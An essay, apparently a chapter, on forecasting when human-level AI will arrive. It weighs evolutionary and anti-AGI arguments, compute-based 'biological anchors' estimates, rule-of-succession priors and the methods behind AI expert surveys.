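Premise 3 is encouraging only if evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Even if intelligence evolved on just one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had. Because of this *observation selection effect*, we may learn little about that difficulty from our own existence.

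How little it tells us depends on an unsettled philosophical dispute. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms. According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Heads and tails are equally likely until you see your room number. If it is between 1 and 10, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, since everyone would have such a number after heads but only 1% of people would after tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more people in them. Tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and seeing a number from 1 to 10 makes the two equally likely.

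The self-indication assumption strongly supports premise 3, since a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains many more observers. It would make easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely as the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, and almost no evidence could overcome that ratio. This is a suspiciously strong conclusion to draw from the fact that we exist. If we use only the self-sampling assumption, we have to look at the details of evolutionary history.

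Some of those details are encouraging. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses went on to develop memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows also became clever separately, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that octopuses and crows did, so the path from simple nerves to a clever animal can't be extremely unlikely. Luck may still have played a part in producing nervous systems, which seem to have evolved only once, or in reaching human-level intelligence, which no other surviving species has done.

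In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that we descend from a lucky exception. Humans appeared after a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime had passed. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. On his view, our ancestors passed through a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole habitable period.

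However, the number of hard steps can't have been very large. If there were n of them, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^n. Current estimates suggest that about four fifths of Earth's habitable period has passed. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that ever produce intelligence would do so this early. With a hundred, about one in five billion would. Hard steps also tend to be spread fairly evenly over a successful planet's history, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

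There may have been no hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest that people appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for them. Animals that breathe oxygen, for instance, could not evolve until the air contained enough of it. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, premise 3 becomes much stronger, because these environmental delays don't apply to engineers building AI.

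### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that thinking is a kind of computation, but claims to prove that learning from data cannot reproduce human thinking in practice.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method that exists now or will ever exist. She can look at as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them, all recorded without error. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

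Pr[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, and A(s) is the program's response. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) contains the ones a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B(s)|/|B| is the success rate of guessing at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. This margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If half of all behaviours are human-like and the margin is 1/n², a program facing situations of 100 bits has to be right only 50.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia is also allowed to fail to find such a program on most attempts.

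The proof works by *reduction*, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a set of example questions with yes-or-no answers, guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which case holds, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.

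Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the questions as "situations" and the answers as "behaviours", and test the resulting program on new questions. We would repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it didn't, there would almost certainly be none. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such method can exist.

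"Intractable" here means NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Faster chips would help little, because the resources required grow astronomically as situations become more complicated.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that, if the theorem applies to real AI, any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until somebody tests it carefully. They say the same of systems that imitate a single broad capacity, such as language. They claim that general AI is neither near nor inevitable, but not that it is impossible in principle. Even if the theorem applies, it is about behaving like a person, while most forecasts are about doing a person's work. A chess program may win with moves that no human would consider,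 and HLMI requires machines to outperform workers but not to resemble them.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more basic problem. The proof requires Dr Ingenia's method to work on every source of examples that a computer could sample efficiently. Some of these sources produce answers with a cryptographic function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find a pattern. Human behaviour is a single source with a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A problem that is intractable in general can be easy in a particular case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard, but it's trivial if all the cities lie along one road.

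Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. But neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that it is intractable to learn to tell whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly light.

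The proof might be repaired by using the fact that people can compute cryptographic functions with pen and paper, which would make some human behaviour unlearnable. But learning may become easy if the examples include the intermediate steps on the paper, or if the data contains code for the function. A repaired proof would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. For example, the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suited images. Nobody has proved that a suitable design exists for human behaviour as a whole, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim otherwise, but the theorem gives no reason to think that there isn't one.

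### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that general AI is impossible, although they believe that the mind is entirely physical. A computer can only run algorithms, and they hold that an algorithm can only implement a mathematical model. The brain is a complex system that constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, and they think nobody will ever have an adequate model of such a system.

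Their argument depends on the idea of *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average across all players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, after 20 rounds the average across all players is £265, but the typical player has £35.

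Machine learning assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life is non-ergodic, so this assumption always fails and good results in training don't guarantee good results on future data. The physicist David Deutsch conjectured that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody has proved this, and that to simulate a brain we would need to know the starting state of about 10^26 particles.

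This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. But premise 2 requires only a machine that behaves as intelligently as people do, which is much less than predicting what a particular person will do. Engineers already train neural networks without writing down the rules that the networks will follow. Landgrebe and Smith also say that human brains respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If a physical brain can do this, they need to explain why no artificial system could. The lack of a guarantee isn't enough, because people have no guarantee that their experience will prepare them for the future either.

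Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of benchmarks is better supported. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after examining 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some problems rejected correct solutions, which understated models' ability, but models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which overstated it. Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad tests don't show that machines lack general intelligence. They predict that better tests will show this, because they think machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a short piece of text).

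### Missing ingredients

Many AI researchers who think general AI is possible still doubt that present methods will produce it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report published in March 2025, and 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports this figure as being about large language models, but the question covered current approaches in general, as van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. Their answer is compatible with general AI arriving soon if someone adds a new method to the existing ones.

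The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the abilities that the AAAI report found lacking in AI systems. The systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and had nothing like human memory for past events. They were also weak at causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. Each claim implies that systems will keep failing at tasks that need the missing ability, however large they become.

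The prediction has failed most clearly for reasoning. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model can't have memorised the answer (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). In the same month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, when the previous record for a whole year was four. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, a slightly smaller share than in human work, so the models weren't just searching for counterexamples.

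These proofs contradict the prediction about unfamiliar sequences of tokens. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has exact rules, unlike a conversation or a career. Mathematics also suits AI because a computer can check a proof, so a system can practise and find out when it is right. Models do worse where answers are harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

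AI has also improved at long-term planning. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how much of the credit belongs to OpenAI, but the agents did keep a difficult project going for that long, although running a company or a clinical trial takes much longer.

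The evidence on continual learning is mixed. The ARC-AGI-3 games showed that written notes can partly substitute for memory without any change to the model. But learning a few games is much easier than learning a job over several months, and some skills are hard to put into notes. A fair test would be to keep an AI system in the same job for half a year and check whether it improved as much as a new employee would.

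Some researchers say that AI lacks a *world model*, an internal picture of how its surroundings work. The strongest form of this claim is false, since the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested had a rough internal map of its maze. But a leading model's trouble with analogue clocks suggests that these pictures can have large gaps.

The claim about embodiment can mean that intelligence needs a body, or that machines can't yet handle physical work. Systems without bodies have now proved famous theorems, so at least some kinds of advanced thinking don't need one. Physical work remains difficult for machines. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026), Waymo calculated that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Yet in November 2026 California barred them from freeways,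 after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most human drivers would have known what to do, even if they had never seen that closure before. HLMI requires machines to cope with surprises like this in every kind of physical work, whereas a superhuman AI researcher wouldn't need to do physical work at all.

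## Estimates from computing power and from the length of the search

Chalmers's argument from the brain and evolution puts human-level AI within centuries, which is too vague for a forecast. Two other methods give dates without relying on anyone's opinion of how promising current AI looks. One estimates how much computation it took to produce human intelligence and when a company could afford that much. The other treats each year since 1956 as a failed attempt to build AGI and calculates how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

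### A brain's worth of computation

Engineers measure the training of an AI model in operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The human brain has very roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal about once a second. If a signal counts as one operation, the brain performs up to about 10^15 operations a second. Growing up and learning a profession takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. A whole upbringing therefore takes

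10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

Google's language model PaLM used more than this in 2022, about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and was far from AGI. The estimate leaves out at least two things: evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, and the learning methods people design may waste far more computation than the brain does.

### Cotra's anchors

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) introduced a much more careful version, now usually called "biological anchors". Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, described the numbers as "very much in flux". The report forecasts *transformative AI*, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This threshold is easier to reach than HLMI, because machines could transform the economy by working alongside people.

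Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. The research group Epoch AI summarises the estimates, each of which is based on a different comparison with biology.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Typical estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% for all three horizons |
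| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

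The lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the simple estimate above. Cotra raised the estimate because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because some company would probably have paid for the training already if it were as cheap as the simple estimate implies.

For the neural-network anchors, Cotra assumed that the finished system would do about as much computation as a brain while it worked. The cost of training it is then

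operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons

Cotra took the number of lessons from research on how much data larger networks need. The middle factor, the *effective horizon*, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but may take months for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the report, and moving up one row in horizon multiplies the computation needed by about 300.

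The genome anchor treats the genome as what is being trained. Each round of feedback then takes years, because in evolution it depends on how well an animal lives. The evolution anchor assumes about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm. Its total of 10^41 operations works out to a few thousand per second for each animal over several hundred million years.

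### From operations to years

In 2020 no project could have afforded 10^34 operations. Cotra projected that three trends would make them affordable. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, better algorithms would halve the operations needed every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years. Cotra capped that spending at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy and assumed that prices and algorithms would eventually stop improving.

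Halving the number of operations needed has the same effect as doubling the number a company can buy. Forecasters therefore combine all three trends into *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. At Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.4, or roughly 2.5, each year. Suppose a company could afford 10^27 operations in 2025 and needed 10^34. Growth at that rate would close the ten-million-fold gap in about 18 years, in 2043.

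Repeating this calculation across all the anchors gave an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because data or regulation could hold back a project that could pay for the computation. The model was probably too pessimistic about the 2070s, because researchers might have found a completely different route by then.

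The forecast depends heavily on the growth rates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, about some of the same trends. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and left the anchors unchanged. This lowered the estimated chance of arrival by 2050 from about 46% to 20%, and by 2100 from 78% to 61%.

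Cotra moved in the opposite direction, to a personal median of 2040 in August 2022, with a 15% chance by 2030. One reason was that Cotra had pictured a system that could do nearly all remote work, but now thought that automating most AI research might be enough, because the automated researchers could build the rest. Cotra had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

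### How far today's training runs have come

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 500 times the simple estimate for a human upbringing but a twentieth of Cotra's lifetime anchor. Many leading models use less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, though a reply points out that the company's largest models may be exceptions.

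These totals understate progress because Cotra's anchors are based on the algorithms of 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, 10^26 operations in 2026 are equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 in 2020. Today's models have therefore passed the lifetime anchor, but would need about a thousand times as much computation to reach the short-horizon one.

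Training runs may not keep growing as fast as they have, because chip supply has grown more slowly. Epoch AI found that the computation used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate.

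The computing power used in training can grow faster than the supply of chips only if training runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, and are building sites that would allow it. In December 2025, Lee expected one Microsoft site to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027 (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

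### Whether brains are a useful guide

The anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41, so the highest is ten trillion times the lowest. Astral Codex Ten argues that averaging them is still meaningful, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the median. Rapid growth also shortens the time between anchors. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches the long-horizon anchor less than 13 years after the short-horizon one, although the long-horizon anchor is 100,000 times larger.

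This reply shows that the result is stable, but not that it is right. If brains are a poor guide to software, the middle anchor is as doubtful as the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, made this objection and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten answers that no such new kind has appeared and that AI has mostly improved through more computation and better use of it, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, because researchers would look for a faster method if the current one was slow. That conclusion now seems more likely to be right than Cotra's original median.

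Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the framework but thought its requirements were too high. In the debate *AI Timelines* (2023), Kokotajlo trusted the comparison with the brain less and doubted that a system must train mostly on long tasks to learn to do them. It might learn nearly everything from short tasks and need only a little practice on long ones, much as a new manager already knows how to read, write and argue.

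The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that a complicated model can depend almost entirely on one or two weak inputs. Nostalgebraist mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but also noted that the forecast for algorithms had little support. Cotra had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model and relied mainly on one study. It found that matching the performance of a 2012 image-recognition program took 44 times fewer operations by 2019, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve results on a narrow, well-defined test.

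The assumption was badly wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. At 10.7-fold growth, the gap of ten million in the earlier example closes in about seven years instead of 18. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development, and got a median of 2043. John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got a median of 2030.

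Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the criticisms of biological anchors but defends them as a way to set limits on when transformative AI will arrive, rather than to give an exact date. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so if it works, the date when it becomes affordable is a rough latest date for transformative AI. Even the evolution anchor isn't a guaranteed maximum for the computation required, because it counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in, and because evolution may have been lucky.

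The part of Cotra's method that converts computation into years has held up better than the part based on biology. A commenter on the draft report pointed out that people can enter their own computing requirement and growth rates, even if they think the real bottleneck is data. The AI Futures Project's model also uses effective compute, but estimates how much is needed from the length of tasks that AI systems can already complete. Sarma and colleagues think computing trends have predictive value because these trends follow from the economics of hardware, but they want independent researchers to test the models built on them. Such testing seems the right priority, given how much one growth rate changed Cotra's answer.

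### Seventy years without success

The second method ignores both brains and chips. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, asked how confident somebody should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The probability of success on the next trial is then

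(successes so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The search for AGI began with the Dartmouth project in 1956 and has gone 70 years without success, so the chance of success in the next year is (0 + 1)/(70 + 2) = 1/72, or about 1.4%. If that year passes without success, the chance for the following year is 1/73, and so on. The chance of at least one success is 10/81, or about 12%, over the next ten years and 50% over the next 71.

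Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found two serious faults in this calculation. Before any research had taken place, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Nobody should be that confident about an ambitious research project. The answer also depends on how long we make each trial. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%, although nothing about the project has changed.

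Davidson's solution was to choose a realistic probability for the first trial. If that probability is 1/N, the chance of success after n failures becomes

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of imaginary successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Setting N to 2 and v to 1 gives Laplace's rule again. If we change the length of a trial, we adjust N to match, so the forecast stays nearly the same.

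To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious technologies that scientists had seriously tried to build, and with inventions that transformed work and society. One set of 11 scientific and technological achievements took a median of 75 years. Davidson considered all these comparisons weak and put the first-year probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. With N = 300 and v = 1, the chance of success next year is 1/370, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

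Counting each calendar year as one trial may be a poor choice, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, or in the computation used for the largest AI systems. If a trial is a 1% increase, every doubling contains about 70 trials, whether it takes twenty years or six months. Faster growth means more trials per year, which raises the estimates. The table gives Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, calculated from the end of 2020.

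| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gave the three kinds of trial equal initial weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failures so far. The central estimates were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1% to 18% for 2036.

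These numbers describe what somebody should have believed in 2021 if they knew how much effort had gone into AI but had never seen what it could do. They are far too low as a complete forecast in December 2026, because they don't account for systems that can prove famous theorems and do a day's worth of programming. Davidson deliberately excluded this kind of evidence. The model also can't represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive in one particular decade.

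The method is still a good answer to the argument that AI will keep failing because it has failed for 70 years. If the annual chance of success starts at 1/300, those 70 years reduce it only to 1/370. Davidson found that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The estimate can also be a starting point for weighing other evidence. An 8% chance means odds of 8 to 92. If somebody thinks the progress since 2021 was ten times more likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't, the odds become 80 to 92, a chance of about 47%. Most of the disagreement is then about how large that factor should be, which can't be determined from the length of the search.

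## What surveys of experts say

Deciding how much recent progress should change a forecast takes judgement, and people who build AI are the obvious ones to ask. Researchers have polled them since at least 1972. The public usually hears the results as a single year, such as 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but that year depends heavily on how the pollsters worded the question, who replied and how they combined the answers.

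### From three answers to one year

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led the surveys that produced the 2047 figure. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains the method. Half of the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers then fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. The 2047 figure is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

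Two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, show how much depends on the last step.

| Respondent | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
| Ben | 2050 | 2085 | 2150 |

In 2050 Ana's curve is at 90% and Ben's is at 10%, so the average curve reaches 50% in that year. Averaging their 50% dates instead gives 2060. If a third respondent, Cara, gives the same forecasts as Ben, the median curve is the same as Ben's and reaches 50% in 2085, because it takes the middle value in each year. The average curve reaches 50% in about 2065, because Ana's curve still makes up a third of it.

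Averaging years gives badly misleading results with real data, because nothing limits how late an answer can be. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of FAOL gave a median answer of 70 years and, according to Adamczewski's tables, a mean of about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers with the median curve and gave HLMI and FAOL equal weight, treating them as two wordings of one question. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original method, applied to HLMI alone, gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the same probabilities. The median curve reaches 20% later because a minority who expect HLMI very soon raise the average in the early years, and it reaches 80% earlier because a minority of firm sceptics lower the average in later years. Pooling the two questions accounts for most of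 the change in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073, since both methods give similar 50% dates for HLMI alone. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the average.

The individual curves are approximate too. Grace's team used a type of curve with two adjustable numbers, which often can't pass through all of a respondent's three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but on the fitted curve the chance was 99.98%. When Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed.

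A single curve also does not show how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's pooled results, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Who replies

Müller and Bostrom collected the results of several early polls. In one that Donald Michie published in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take for a computer to show adult human intelligence, and the most common answer was more than 50 years. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project, 41% of the 123 people who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. But 21 people who filled in a questionnaire at a 2009 conference on AGI gave a 50% chance that AI would be doing Nobel-level research by 2045.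 The difference probably has more to do with who attended than with three years of progress, since people who think general AI is impossible don't often go to conferences about building it.

Müller and Bostrom's own poll of 2012 and 2013 had the same difficulty. Among those who replied, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2048 for people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2040 for people from two AGI conferences, 2050 for members of the Greek AI association, and 2050 for the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The AGI conference-goers gave the earliest date and also had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. They made up 72 of the 170 respondents, and the overall median was also 2040.

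Respondents could also tick "never". Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, which made little difference to the dates for a 50% chance of HLMI, because only 4% ticked "never" for that question. But 16.5% said the chance would never reach 90%. If "never" had counted as later than any year, the median date for a 90% chance would have been later than the published 2075.

Grace's team sends its surveys to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals, whatever they work on and whether or not they are interested in AGI. In 2023 the invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey describes several precautions against bias, including a $50 payment and an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress".

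The team also looked into who had not replied. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Those who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and in all three published surveys they expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who studied in North America. A more representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Sarma and colleagues worry about the opposite bias, since people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to answer. AI Impacts could compare the careers of people who did and didn't reply, but not their opinions about AI.

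### Every task or every job

The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 used almost identical questions, so we can compare their results directly.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is smaller at low probabilities. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037.

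The researchers assigned the two questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents can't explain the gap. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about occupations (FAOL). The order of the questions may have contributed to the gap. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they were already thinking of a very hard case when they forecast FAOL. The HLMI group didn't get these questions first. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may also have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even if machines could do them better.

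Thoughts of manual work can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears for a desk job. When the question specified the number of years, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that machines would be able to do *every* task within 20 years. The median chance that they would be able to do the job of an AI researcher by 2043, also 20 years away, was only 10%. These answers are inconsistent if AI research is one of the tasks. People seem to give later dates when they think about an occupation, perhaps because a job title brings to mind many duties that the word "task" does not.

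The survey also gives a third estimate, which uses neither word. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL, but it supports the earlier date only weakly, because HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

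Readers mostly see the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Naming a year or giving a probability

Respondents also give later dates when asked for probabilities by fixed years than when asked to name a year. Those asked to name the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years away. When others were asked for probabilities, their median was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

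The combined curves show the same effect. The curve for people who named years reaches 50% in 2040, 17 years away, and the curve for people who gave probabilities reaches it in 2057, 34 years away. Both groups were describing the same event, and people were assigned to them at random. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two dates, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either.

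The effect is large compared with the changes that make the news. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers did change their minds. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but people from the new venues held similar views to people from the original ones, and even the 34-year wait from the more cautious wording was shorter than the 37 years that both wordings together had given in 2022.

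Their forecasts for particular abilities changed much less. Both surveys covered 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. On average, the forecast dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. This is partly because researchers already expected AI to do most of the tasks within ten years, so the dates had little room to move. But the small change also suggests that many researchers revised a general impression of AI without working through what would have to happen first.

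AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The survey's latest published forecasts were therefore from 2023, before most of the recent progress in reasoning and mathematics.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

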